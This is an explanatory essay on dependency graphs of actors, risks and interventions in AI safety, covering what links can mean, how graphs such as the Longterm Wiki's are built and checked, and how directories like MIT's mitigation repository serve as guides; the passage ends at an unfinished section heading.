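# Dependency Graphs of Actors, Risks and Interventions in AI Safety: How They Are Built and What They Can Show

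## What these graphs contain and what a line can mean

In AI safety, a dependency graph is a diagram in which points represent things such as organisations, risks and interventions, and each line represents a relation between two of them. Researchers draw these graphs by hand, compile them from databases or generate them from the text of papers. Some graphs cover only AI models and their datasets, and some only the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Others are broader. The *Entity Relationship Graph* in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, includes risks, organisations, policies and interventions.

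Two graphs can look alike even though their lines mean quite different things, and a reader who mistakes one meaning for another will draw conclusions the graph doesn't support.

### A graph with six nodes

A small invented example illustrates the vocabulary. Its graph has six nodes joined by seven links. The first two nodes are a developer, which is building an AI system, and an evaluator, an outside organisation that works with the developer and checks AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The third is the competitive pressure the developer faces from its rivals. The fourth is thorough testing before release, which may or may not happen. The fifth is a possible harmful release, meaning that the developer releases a system that goes on to do serious damage. The sixth is a testing rule, a possible government requirement to carry out the tests.

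| From | Relation | To | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | lowers | Thorough testing | minus |
| Competitive pressure | raises | Harmful release | plus |
| Thorough testing | lowers | Harmful release | minus |
| Testing rule | raises | Thorough testing | plus |
| Evaluator | raises | Thorough testing | plus |
| Developer | carries out | Thorough testing | none |
| Developer | funds | Evaluator | none |

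The nodes, or points, in this graph are of several kinds. The developer and the evaluator are actors, organisations able to do something. Competitive pressure is a risk factor, something that makes harm more likely but is not itself a harm. Harmful release is an outcome, and the testing rule is an intervention, an action meant to reduce a risk. Thorough testing is harder to classify because it is both an intervention by the developer and the result the rule is meant to produce.

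All seven links are directed, as their arrowheads show. Swapping the ends would change the meaning, because "pressure lowers testing" is a different claim from "testing lowers pressure". Five links also have a sign, which is plus where more of the first node brings more of the second and minus where it brings less. None has a weight, which is a number for how strong or how frequent the relation is. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of the keywords that authors attach to their papers, uses links that have weights but no direction. The weight grows with the number of papers in which both keywords appear.

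A path is a series of links that follows the arrows from one node to another. The rule raises testing and testing lowers harmful release, so a path of two links leads from the rule to harmful release. Multiplying their signs (plus times minus) gives a minus, which means the rule lowers harmful release along this path. Pressure affects harmful release both directly and through testing. The path through testing has two minus signs, which multiply to a plus, so pressure raises harmful release by both routes. This method works only when every link on the path has a sign. A path also runs from the developer through the evaluator to harmful release, but its first link is funding, and the sign of that link is not obvious because more money could pay for more tests or make the evaluator more lenient.

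The degree of a node is the number of links attached to it. Thorough testing has degree 5, with four links coming in and one going out. The testing rule has degree 1, and the developer, the evaluator, competitive pressure and harmful release each have degree 2. Degree is the simplest centrality measure, a score of how prominent a node's position is. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* uses it to gauge research interest in a topic, which seems reasonable when the nodes are keywords.

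A feedback loop is a chain of influence that returns to the node where it began. The example has none, though arguably it should. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes how a company that cuts safety testing to release sooner pressures its competitors to do the same. An arrow from testing back to pressure would capture this, with a minus sign because less testing means more pressure. Together with the existing arrow from pressure to testing, it would form a self-reinforcing loop.

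### Five meanings of a link

Drawing a link in a graph doesn't determine what the link means. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, the statistician Dawid (2024) points out that a graph is a geometric object with no necessary relation to any model of the world, so whoever uses it has to supply the interpretation. Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, made a similar complaint about semantic networks, the graphs in which AI researchers of his day stored facts. He wanted people to spell out the intended meaning of each type of link, and he held that knowing what a statement means requires some way of deciding whether it is true. Links in AI safety graphs have at least five meanings, and what would make a link false is different for each.

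The weakest thing a line can mean is that two terms appear in the same text. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and drew a graph of the terms in them, linking two terms whenever they occur in the same title or abstract. Such a link is wrong only if no title or abstract contains both terms. It doesn't show why they appear together, since an abstract reporting that a method does nothing against some risk would produce the same line as one reporting success. Weights, shown as the thickness of lines, need the same care. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) maps what Reddit users report about chatbots, with 32,302 relations connecting seven chatbots to seven broad categories and 25,938 specific types of risk. The line between GPT and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model makes up) is thick because users often mention the two together. A chatbot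 with more users could well have thicker lines without being less reliable.

Other links record that one thing supplies or funds another. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) charts 262 datasets, models and applications, joined by 356 dependencies, as of March 2023. It defines an asset's dependencies as the assets required to build it. For example, LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images, is a dependency of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which is a dependency of the editing tool Stable Diffusion Reimagine. Build records showing that Stable Diffusion's developers never used LAION-5B would refute the first link, just as financial accounts would refute a funding link. Often no such records are public. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company constructed its dataset. Bommasani and colleagues call such assets, which must exist but about which the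 public knows almost nothing, "dark matter". The arrows can also mislead, because two careful people may draw the same link in opposite directions, one from dataset to model to show supply and the other from model to dataset to show dependence.

A causal link is a stronger claim, that changing the first thing will change the second. In Dawid's definition, A affects B if the probabilities of B's possible values depend on the value to which someone sets A from outside. Testing a causal link therefore takes an experiment or a substitute for one. "Competitive pressure lowers testing" is a causal claim that informed people believe. A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, traced quite severe harm scenarios to competition, by way of corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. This is expert opinion, which is much weaker evidence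 than an experiment. Dawid's definition is awkward for graphs that include actors, because a cause has to be something that could have been different. "The evaluator raises testing" must be shorthand for a comparison between a developer with an outside evaluator and the same developer without one.

A link can also mean that one claim is evidence for another. Engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and *LITMUS* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted the method to AI systems as templates for arguments grounded in evidence. A link in such an argument might run from "the model failed every hacking test" to "the model cannot carry out a serious attack". The link is false if the model would be just as likely to fail the tests whether or not it could carry out such an attack, for example because a fault made the tests impossible to pass.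 Evidence links often run from effect to cause, as when a harmful release is some evidence that earlier testing was not thorough.

Other links run from an intervention to the risk it is meant to address. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's catalogue of AI risks and a graph that links risks to detectors and recommended actions. The detectors run alongside an AI system and check for problems such as social bias. The recommended actions come from the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. A link means only that someone designed or recommended the remedy for that risk, so it can be correct even if the remedy does not work.

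Many graphs use lines with more than one meaning, which does little harm if the reader can tell the meanings apart. Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, drew diagrams in which arrows lead from one step towards catastrophe to the next, while green arrows run from interventions to the steps they are meant to make less likely or less severe. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a stricter key. A vertical line without an arrowhead means that the lower node is a cause of the upper one, a horizontal arrow means that the left node influences the right one, and interventions appear in separate black boxes.

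The six-node graph has no key, and it needs one because its links mean different things. Four are causal claims: both links from pressure, the link from testing to harmful release, and the link from the evaluator to testing. Two show supply, since the developer provides the testing and pays the evaluator. The link from the rule to testing is harder to classify. Its plus sign suggests an established effect, but the text of a rule shows only what its drafters intended. Developers might comply only on paper, or might already have been testing that thoroughly. Anyone who follows the path from the rule to harmful release and concludes that the rule makes such releases rarer is treating an intended effect as an established one.

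### Observing a variable and setting it

The causal meaning depends on the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. Suppose developers that test thoroughly are found to have fewer harmful releases. The tests may account for some of the difference. But in the example, competitive pressure both lowers testing and directly raises harmful release, so the developers that test thoroughly will tend to be those under little pressure, which would have had fewer harmful releases anyway. If a government instead compelled every developer to test thoroughly, the tests would still catch problems, but the pressure would be unchanged. Observed thorough testing therefore predicts fewer harmful releases than imposed thorough testing does, even if the tests are identical. Dawid distinguishes the two situations by recording separately which value a variable took and how it came to take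 it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) includes both a variable that the researchers set and one that they only observed. In each round, pairs of participants chose between Safe development, which moved them one step along a race, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their private risk of a setback. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and their preregistered comparison of 60 and 90 per cent showed no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. They did not set who fell behind; a player was behind when the opponent had chosen Unsafe more often. An exploratory analysis found that players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe themselves. This finding is a little fragile, because for rounds after both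 players had chosen Safe, the link between position and choice is significant in a model that includes the player's first move (p = 0.048) but not in one that omits it (p = 0.113). To justify the word "drives" in the title, the researchers would have had to do something like assign head starts at random. They also did not vary competitive pressure itself, since every pair raced under the same rules, so the experiment does not directly test the arrow from pressure to testing.

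### What people want from the graphs

Which meaning of a link matters most depends on what the graph is for, and there are roughly three views of what that is. On the most modest view, a graph is a guide to the field. Bagehorn and colleagues built theirs to help practitioners move between rival lists of risks and find possible remedies for a risk. For this purpose, a link only has to lead to something relevant.

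A graph can also map the causal paths to harm. Convergence Analysis drew its diagrams to show where people could intervene. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend that AI companies have groups draw such maps together and then search them for central events and feedback loops. Neither approach puts probabilities on the arrows.

Other graphs include probabilities. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops in which each node has a table of probabilities given the nodes that point to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such networks as well suited to modelling complex causal chains and to updating probabilities with new evidence. Adding probabilities does not by itself make the arrows causal. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II Graphical Models* separates causal graphs from statistical ones, which need not have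 any causal interpretation, and Dawid shows how little an arrowhead may mean in a purely statistical graph. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all encode the same assumption, that once B is known, A gives no further information about C. Observations of the three variables therefore cannot show which graph is right, but anyone who hopes to change C by changing A needs to know.

The views differ on whether a node's position shows its influence. A guide doesn't need to assume that it does, but a company that searches its causal map for central events relies on some version of that assumption. The views also differ on feedback, which causal mappers look for, Bayesian networks exclude by definition, and Convergence Analysis lists among the things its diagrams were not designed to capture. Finally, they differ on priorities. Someone who wants a guide may be content to find the right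 organisation or paper, while someone who puts probabilities on the arrows usually hopes to learn where the next sum of money or year of work would reduce risk the most. It is an open question whether people who consult such a graph choose better than people who do not.

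## How a graph is built and how far its links can be trusted

To build a graph, someone chooses a question, lists the things to include, sorts them into types, draws links and merges duplicates. They then check the graph, use software to arrange and measure it, and keep it up to date. A different choice at any of these steps can produce a noticeably different picture of the same field, and most of these choices are invisible in the finished picture.

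The Longterm Wiki is a useful example because much of its planning and error-checking is public. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that works on forecasting and estimation, started it as an experiment in having language models write an entire reference work. He relies heavily on Anthropic's model Claude and warns that any percentage or letter grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. He describes the whole project as early and experimental.

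### Choosing the question and the nodes

LongtermWiki, an overview of the wiki project's plans, describes a tool for funders, researchers and policymakers who want to know where the next "marginal dollar or researcher-hour" should go. In principle, then, a thing belongs in the graph only if knowing about it could change where the money or time goes. A historian of the field would also keep organisations that closed years ago. The plan assigns about 30 per cent of the effort to pages on risks, interventions and models, and about 25 per cent to a graph of cruxes, the uncertainties on which larger disagreements depend.

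A separate diagram by Gooen runs from "root factors" through scenarios to the ultimate outcomes of very powerful AI arriving. One reader thought it needed a layer of philosophical assumptions before the outcomes, since the idea of an existential catastrophe rests on many of them. Gooen feared that this would become overwhelming, and preferred to start with whatever bears on the decisions of the site's audience. He also concedes that the diagram caters to the preferences and biases of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, and of some AI safety people in particular. These choices are reasonable for a first draft, but someone who sees the diagram without this background can't tell that a layer is missing.

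Leaving something out can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose the builder of the six-node graph had left out competitive pressure because it is hard to measure. The graph would lose one node and two links, and readers could not tell from it that testing may be only part of the reason developers that test thoroughly have fewer harmful releases.

After setting the boundary, the builder must decide how finely to divide what lies inside it. Thorough testing could be one node or two, with one for tests of hacking ability and the other for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. If each new node inherits all five of the old node's links, the graph grows from seven links to twelve. The degree of the testing rule rises from 1 to 2, and the degrees of the developer, the evaluator, competitive pressure and harmful release all rise from 2 to 3, although nothing in the world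 has changed.

Each node in the wiki has a stable identifier, such as "racing-dynamics", and links refer to that identifier, so an editor can rename or move a page without breaking the links to it. This matters because the project's founder tells readers to expect pages to move and terminology to vary.

### Fixing the types

The next decision is which types of node and link to allow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work on very large graphs of facts, list the choices as which entities become nodes, which properties become links, and what schema (the set of rules for what a graph may contain) governs both. They complain that builders usually either bury these choices in program code or let a language model extract relations as it goes along, and that the resulting schemas are hard to reuse. They propose designing the schema first.

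Turning a property into a link can greatly change a graph's structure. For example, a developer's home country could be a line of text in the developer's file, or it could be a node with a link from every developer based there. The second choice makes the United States one of the most connected nodes in any graph of AI companies, and puts any two American developers two steps apart even if they have nothing else in common.

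The wiki has ten types of entity: risks, risk factors, safety agendas, interventions, policies, capabilities, models, cruxes, concepts and organisations. A reader can tell a risk from an organisation at a glance, but the key of the *Entity Relationship Graph* shows both policies and organisations in blue. The developer, the evaluator and the testing rule would therefore look alike, though the first two are actors and the third is something a government might do. The key has no colours for different kinds of line, so a reader cannot tell funding from causation.

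The Longterm Wiki draws its cause-effect diagrams separately from its entity graph, and they are more explicit, with a label that shows the direction of an effect when a reader points at a line. The wiki's *Causal Diagram Visualization*, a survey of drawing tools, describes these diagrams as conceptual causal chains and contrasts them with the diagrams statisticians use to decide which variables to adjust for. A line in a cause-effect diagram at least has a specific one of the five meanings a link can have, while a line in the entity graph shows only that a person or model entered a relation in the data.

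### Drawing the links

Documents, experts and language models can all supply links, and each source is prone to different errors. Redshank's *Wiki Graph*, the documentation for an investigation tool, describes the simplest use of documents. The program looks for names in bold on each entity's page and draws a directed link for every cross-reference it finds. This is quick and consistent, but a link shows only that one entity's page mentions another entity.

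Experts can supply what the documents leave out, such as a private understanding that a deadline will not move. But they can also draw a link just because it is familiar, and a group drawing a graph together may adopt its most confident member's version.

Claude generated most of the lines in Gooen's diagram of root factors and outcomes, and he says they could use more work. The wiki has a routine for making cause-effect diagrams in which a language model suggests variables and relations and a person refines them. Such a model was presumably trained on a lot of AI safety writing and will tend to suggest the links that this writing asserts. It would very likely suggest "competitive pressure lowers testing", for example, because so many people have made that claim. The link may well be true, but its appearance in the graph adds no evidence for it, because the graph is repeating opinions that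 people have already published.

The builder also has to decide which links to leave out. The *graph data model* of Wellcome Collection, a museum and library, covers artworks, books and images. It omits direct links from an image to its subjects, which software can find through the work the image belongs to. This saves effort in a catalogue and loses little. In a causal graph, omitting a direct link because an indirect path exists would be a mistake, since the direct link makes a separate claim. For example, competitive pressure leads to harmful release through its effect on testing, but a direct link would mean that pressure contributes to harmful release even if testing stays the same. Without that link, the graph would imply that a rule keeping testing at a high level would completely remove the effect of pressure.

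### Merging duplicates

Different documents use different names for the same thing, so building a graph requires merging duplicates. Redshank compares the spelling of names using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Its documentation gives the example of merging "ACME CORPORATION" with "Acme Corp".

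Spelling alone is a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same thing. If capitals are ignored, the two Acme names are seven deletions apart, while "GPT-4" and "GPT-5", which are different models, are only one substitution apart. Dividing by the length of the longer name gives distances of 44 per cent for Acme and 20 per cent for GPT, so the pair that should stay separate still looks closer. In his high-level diagram, Gooen replaced the usual term "accident risk" with "AI takeover", and no comparison of spelling would suggest that the two are related. A person or a language model has to judge from their meaning whether they should be one node.

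A missed duplicate can break a path. If half of the documents behind the six-node graph called thorough testing "pre-release evaluation" and the builder didn't notice, the testing node, which has degree 5, could be split into two nodes with degrees 3 and 2. The first would have the links from the testing rule, competitive pressure and the developer. The second would have the link from the evaluator and the link to harmful release. Every link would still be correct, but no path would lead from the rule to harmful release, and a reader could conclude that the rule has no bearing on safety.

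Merging too many nodes loses a different kind of information. If the builder groups the developer and the evaluator under "AI organisations", the funding link between them runs from that node to itself. Many programs drop such links or draw them as small circles that are easy to overlook, so readers can miss the possible conflict of interest.

### Layout

A program positions the nodes on the screen, and readers tend to read too much into the arrangement. Two risks that appear side by side may have no link. One common method treats links as springs and makes all nodes repel one another, so linked nodes usually end up close together, but the result can depend on where the nodes started. In the wiki's entity graph, readers can also drag the nodes around.

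The wiki uses Dagre for its causal diagrams, a program that arranges nodes in layers so that the arrows all run one way. In the six-node graph, Dagre could put the developer, competitive pressure and the testing rule in the top row, the evaluator below them, then testing, and harmful release at the bottom. The rows show only how many arrows lead up to each node, not when things happen, though they look a little like a timeline. If someone added the arrow from testing back to pressure, pressure would have to be both above and below testing, so the wiki's survey lists feedback loops as unsupported. It suggests that editors might describe known loops in words, which would help careful readers but wouldn't change the diagram.

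Whoever builds a graph also chooses how much detail to show. The wiki's survey recommends starting with a simple view and letting the reader expand it. It describes four levels of detail for the wiki's own causal model, and the most detailed is meant to show all 160 factors. At the top level, some important things are hidden inside larger categories. A reader objected that governance was only a subcomponent of Gooen's diagram, although it could arguably control everything at the top level. Gooen answered that many critical things are "just subcomponents" and that he had aimed for breadth and elegance.

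### The wiki's size and its missing links

In January 2026, the entity graph had 150 nodes and 295 links. Each link connects two nodes, so the mean degree (the average number of links per node) was 2 × 295 / 150, or about 3.9. The page also ranks the nodes by degree, with Anthropic first.

Density is the share of possible links that are present. Counting each pair once, 150 nodes have 150 × 149 ÷ 2 = 11,175 possible links, and the graph's 295 links are 2.6 per cent of these. The program *llm-wiki-engine 0.2.0*, which computes statistics for wiki graphs, counts a link from A to B and a link from B to A as two possibilities, so its formula would give a density of 1.3 per cent.

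Density is also a bad way to compare graphs of different sizes. The six-node graph has seven of 15 possible links, a density of 47 per cent, although each node has only 2.3 links on average. The wiki's graph would need more than 5,000 links to be as dense. Large graphs of this sort are nearly always sparse, since no organisation deals with half of the others, so low density alone is weak evidence of how complete a graph is.

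The 38 unlinked nodes, a quarter of the total, are more informative. The remaining nodes have a mean degree of 5.3. Twenty of the unlinked nodes appear by name. Eleven of those are about debates, such as whether existential risk from AI is real and whether to pause AI development. Five are possible futures, including "misaligned-catastrophe" and "aligned-agi".

The graph therefore contains a catastrophe that no path leads to. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has 20 links, but a funder who followed them all as far as they go would never reach the outcome that the research is supposed to prevent. Deleting both arrows into harmful release would have the same effect on the six-node graph. The remaining five links would still describe who funds whom and what affects testing, but nothing would connect them to harm.

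The wiki's contributors probably think these outcomes have causes, but either hadn't entered the relations or had entered them only in the separate causal diagrams. A missing link may mean that there is no relation, that the builder looked and found too little evidence, or that nobody looked. In a causal diagram meant for calculation, a missing arrow is a definite claim that one thing has no direct effect on another, but in a graph assembled page by page, it often means only that nobody has filled in that part yet. A builder could remove much of the ambiguity by recording which pairs somebody had considered.

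### Clusters that don't add up

The wiki groups its nodes with a method called label propagation. Each node starts with its own label. The program then visits the nodes one by one and gives each the most common label among its neighbours. If labels tie, it picks one of them, usually at random, or leaves the node as it is. It repeats this process until no label needs to change, and nodes that share a label form a cluster. In its basic form, the method ignores what the links mean and which way they point.

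In the six-node graph, much can depend on how the program breaks ties. Suppose it visits the developer first. The developer's two neighbours, testing and the evaluator, have different labels, and the program picks the evaluator's at random. Next it visits competitive pressure, where the labels of testing and harmful release are tied, and picks that of harmful release. The evaluator and harmful release then have ties among their neighbours' labels too, and both keep their current labels. When the program reaches testing, two neighbours have the evaluator's label and two have that of harmful release. Whichever label it picks, the testing rule will take the same one, because testing is its only neighbour.

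One run of the program could therefore group testing and the rule with competitive pressure and harmful release, leaving the developer and the evaluator as a pair. Another could group testing and the rule with the developer and the evaluator, leaving competitive pressure and harmful release as the pair. If the first ties all go to testing's label, all six nodes end up in one cluster. Without the links' arrowheads and signs, no method could choose between the first two groupings, because competitive pressure and harmful release connect to testing in exactly the same way as the developer and the evaluator do.

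Larger graphs usually contain more structure than this, and some of their clusters will be the same in every run. A builder can identify these clusters by running the program many times.

More basically, the wiki's cluster sizes are inconsistent with its node count. The page reports 21 clusters and gives the sizes of eight: 58, 57, 55, 13, 12, 12, 10 and 9. These add up to 226, but the graph has only 150 nodes, and label propagation puts each node in exactly one cluster. The three largest clusters alone total 170. The page presumably excludes the 38 unlinked nodes, since counting each as its own cluster would give at least 38 clusters. That leaves only 112 nodes for all 21.

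The program may have counted entities from a larger dataset than the page displays, or it may have allowed clusters to overlap. Whatever the reason, the cluster sizes don't support any claim about how the field divides. Someone still needs to check that automatically computed statistics add up.

### What automatic checks catch

A program can find many faults in a graph without using any information about AI. It can confirm that both ends of every link exist, no two nodes share an identifier and each node has a permitted type. The wiki's software, for example, treats it as an error if an editor exempts a page from the update schedule but also gives it an update frequency. A schema can also restrict which types a link may join. If only actors may fund things, the software will reject an entry in which the testing rule funds the evaluator.

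Now suppose someone enters the link from testing to harmful release with a plus sign. The entry passes every check, because both identifiers exist, both types are permitted, and plus is one of the two signs the schema allows. Along the path from the testing rule, plus times plus now gives plus, so the graph implies that a rule requiring safety tests makes harmful releases more common. AI Engineer's *knowledge graphs*, a trade guide to the technology, makes the general point using a software dependency as its example. A graph records that somebody asserted the dependency, but doesn't prove that the list of dependencies is complete, current or correct.

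Longterm Wiki goes further than most by comparing its records with outside sources, again automatically. Its public dashboard, *All Source Checks*, listed the totals for 9 April 2026, and the wiki had newer totals on 22 May.

| Result | 9 April 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,194 | 10,239 |
| Confirmed | 8,564 | 7,562 |
| Contradicted by a source | 381 | 141 |
| Outdated | 22 | 28 |
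| Other issues | 2,040 | 1,194 |
| Impossible to verify | 1,187 | 1,314 |
| Accuracy rate stated by the wiki | 96% | 98% |

The stated accuracy rate is generous. It divides the confirmed records by the sum of the confirmed, contradicted and outdated ones, which for May is 7,562 out of 7,731, or 98 per cent. Records with other issues, which seem to be mainly those that a source supports only in part, are left out. If they counted as failures, the rate for May would be 85 per cent. Confirmed records make up 74 per cent of everything checked. Each figure is correct, but a reader who sees only "98%" will probably take it for something closer to the share of all checked records that were confirmed.

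Some of the unverifiable records are correct. The number of dead links to sources rose from 38 to 265 between the two dates, and a record can still be true after its source page disappears. Another unverifiable record lists an organisation's founders as two strings of letters and numbers beginning with "sid". These look like the wiki's internal identifiers for people, which no outside source would contain. Stable identifiers keep a graph's links intact, but here they seem to have kept the checker from confirming a simple fact.

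The more serious limitation is the subject matter of the records. Fifty consecutive entries in the May list all give details of organisations, people or products, such as revenue, headquarters, year of birth or number of users, and none is a claim that one thing raises or lowers another. A high score on such facts suggests that the text of a page is accurate, but it is very little evidence that the arrows in a causal diagram are correct.

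Extending the source checks to causal links would help only partly. A checker could confirm that a cited survey respondent attributed severe harms to competition between developers, but that would show only what the respondent believes.

### Measuring the reliability of links

Errors matter more when a reader follows several links in a row. If 90 per cent of the links in a graph are true and the errors are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that every link in a path of two is right, and a 66 per cent chance for a path of four. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a language model's mistake about one risk may make every link to that risk wrong. Some parts of the graph would then be much less accurate than others.

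One way to estimate reliability is to have two people independently draw links from the same documents. The share of node pairs on which they agree is almost useless as a measure in a sparse graph. If two people each draw 295 links among 150 nodes, with none in common, they disagree about 590 pairs. But they agree that the other 10,585 pairs have no link, which gives an agreement rate of 95 per cent.

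A better score divides the number of links that both people drew by the number that at least one of them drew. In the imaginary case this gives zero. If two people each drew seven links for the six-node graph and had five in common, they would have drawn nine different links between them, and the score would be five ninths, or 56 per cent. A stricter version would count a link as shared only if both people also gave it the same direction and sign. A causal graph needs the stricter version, because a link with the wrong sign is worse than no link.

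A similar comparison can test a language model against people, but it needs two scores: the share of the model's links that the people also drew, and the share of the people's links that the model found. A model that proposes very few links can score well on the first and badly on the second. Comparing two runs of the same model shows less, because they might produce identical graphs either because the documents are clear or because the model makes the same mistake each time. Agreement between people has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since two members of one community may have picked up the same beliefs about what causes what.

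### Whether a rough graph is cheap to correct

The natural defence of a machine-made graph is that its faults can be fixed. Gooen estimates that adding a basic page costs about $3 to $6, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30, so new basic pages for all 150 nodes would cost about $450 to $900. A team of experts would spend far more on a first draft and might then be reluctant to change it. A rough graph also gives people something specific to disagree with, which is often easier than starting from nothing.

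The source checks partly support this. In the six weeks between the two sets of figures, the number of contradicted records fell from 381 to 141. Editors or their software may have corrected many of them, but the total number of records also fell by nearly 2,000, so some contradicted records may have been removed rather than corrected.

Gooen's prices cover writing pages but not checking whether the links are true. A single review of all 295 links would take a knowledgeable person about 74 hours at 15 minutes per link, and a causal claim can easily take longer than 15 minutes to assess. Asking the model to rewrite a page costs a few dollars, but the new version may repeat the old mistake. The dashboard marks a contradicted revenue figure for immediate correction, but a false link looks just like a true one, so somebody has to suspect it before anyone will correct it.

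Keeping the graph current also takes work. The project's plan sets aside about a tenth of its effort for this, including tracking which pages are out of date. Links go out of date too, and are harder to monitor than pages. For example, the developer in the six-node graph may stop funding the evaluator next year, and unless that link is dated, nothing in the graph will indicate that it needs rechecking. According to the plan, earlier reference projects showed that a single editorial owner is essential. One owner can keep the meaning of a link consistent across pages, but the graph then depends heavily on that person's judgement.

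How much a false link matters depends on what the reader does with it. Moving a grant because of one is much worse than losing a minute or two on an irrelevant page.

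## The case for graphs as guides to the field

The main argument for using these graphs as guides is that a reader who follows an unhelpful link loses little. A book's index is useful even though it doesn't show what causes what, and a guide to AI safety can be useful in the same way. Readers can learn from it which organisations exist, what people have already proposed and where to read more, and then judge the organisations and proposals for themselves.

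Newcomers want guides like this. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* was drawn by someone who had spent 6 to 12 months getting to know the field and found it hard to navigate, with seemingly countless organisations and many kinds of work. The two main routes into the field, technical research and governance, are also crowded. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, reported 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship. Someone choosing a career can therefore gain a lot from learning that other kinds of work exist, which a map can show without a causal theory. The mapmaker hoped that others might use the map to find bottlenecks but didn't attempt this. That seems wise, because a part of the field with few organisations may be neglected or may not need many.

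### What four designs let a reader ask

The AISafety.com map, an online directory of the field, has no links between organisations. Each entry consists of a name, a short description and one or more categories, such as advocacy, forecasting or funding. The advocacy category includes PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to pause AI development, and the Future of Life Institute, which is also listed under governance and funding. The categories don't show who funds PauseAI. But the map also has no links that can go out of date, and anyone can check an entry by visiting the organisation's website. The map lists the researcher Paul Christiano's blog, which is no longer active, because its archive is still worth reading. That entry is useful to someone learning about the field, though it would be of little use for allocating grants.

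A map of AI governance posted on the Effective Altruism Forum is organised by function instead. It describes 17 activities, from research on broad strategy to the evaluation of policies, and gives typical actors and outputs for each. Three pathways connect the activities: governments make law, companies agree on industry norms, or a coalition inside one company changes that company's policies.

The legal pathway shows the steps within one arrow of the six-node graph, the one from the testing rule to thorough testing. Think tanks research and recommend the rule, and lobbyists take it to officials. Lawmakers pass it, and regulators and standards bodies specify what counts as thorough. The developer's compliance staff turn the requirement into company policy, managers change the company's testing, and auditors check the records. Someone who wants to work on the rule can see what kinds of people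 to contact at each stage.

The two maps also give different impressions of the same actor. The AISafety.com map places OpenAI under capabilities research and empirical research. The governance map lists OpenAI's policy team as an example of people who draft policy recommendations and lobby for them. A reader who used only the first map's categories would not learn that the company tries to influence the rules it may later have to follow. The governance map also rates its creators' understanding of each activity as high or low, and lists five areas it leaves out, including military uses and trade. These notes are an easy way to keep readers from assuming that work missing from the map is also missing from the field.

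Bagehorn and colleagues address a different problem, which is that lists of risks use different names for similar things. Their AI Risk Atlas, developed at IBM, groups risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, in the process of running it, in its outputs, or in non-technical matters. The accompanying software, Risk Atlas Nexus, links the Atlas to other lists, including those of MIT and NIST. For example, the Atlas entry for hallucination is linked to "confabulation" in NIST's framework and "overreliance" in a list by OWASP, a software security group. A company that has already filed its tests under NIST's term can therefore find IBM's material on hallucination without refiling them.

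Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, which is a fault in the model's output, while overreliance is a mistake by people who trust that output too much. The looser match between hallucination and overreliance is still useful to someone looking for things to read, because a remedy for one problem may reduce the harm from the other. Anyone counting risks would need to keep the two separate.

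The Nexus can also start from a description of how a company plans to use an AI system. A language model picks out the risks that seem relevant, and the graph links these to tests and remedies. Bagehorn and colleagues report that many of IBM's business customers have used the Atlas to think about the risks of their systems. This is some evidence of demand, but it comes from the company that makes the tool and doesn't show that any of those systems became safer.

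The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* presents a repository of 2,206 mitigations, its word for interventions, from 47 frameworks. The repository works as a graph, though it looks like a large table. Each mitigation is a node linked to its source document, the kind of actor that should carry it out, the stage in an AI system's life when it should happen, and the risk it addresses. A reader can therefore combine these links to find, for example, everything developers should do about one risk before releasing a system. The initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) describes a companion tool that uses shared categories to put risks, reported incidents and governance documents side by side.

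### How MIT compiled its list

The MIT team searched three databases of academic and other literature and screened over 12,000 records. It also consulted 104 experts, who suggested 90 more documents. The 47 frameworks it included date from 2018 to 2026, and about half are from 2025. On average, each supplied about 47 mitigations. The main findings are that people have proposed a very large number of ways to address AI risk, and that many of the frameworks are recent.

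The team then grouped the mitigations by what each is meant to achieve and how, and revised the groups after feedback from 45 experts. A language model helped classify the entries, and the team checked its classifications against those of human reviewers.

Classifying by actor and risk as well is an important addition. The repository's forerunner, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), contained 831 mitigations from 13 documents. Its compilers considered sorting them by actor or by risk, but a scheme based partly on the stages of a system's life accommodated more of them. The resulting taxonomy of 23 subcategories sorted the mitigations well, leaving only 16 unclassified, but the subcategories alone couldn't show who should act on which risk. The newer repository records actor and risk separately, so its compilers no longer had to choose one way to sort.

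The team included only frameworks that apply across sectors, and excluded documents about a single sector, type of AI system or risk. This kept the task manageable but affects what the repository can show. *LITMUS* describes a related trade-off in choosing sources for a catalogue of risks. Searching the live web finds new risks sooner, but a collection of vetted documents is more credible.

### Who should act on competitive dynamics?

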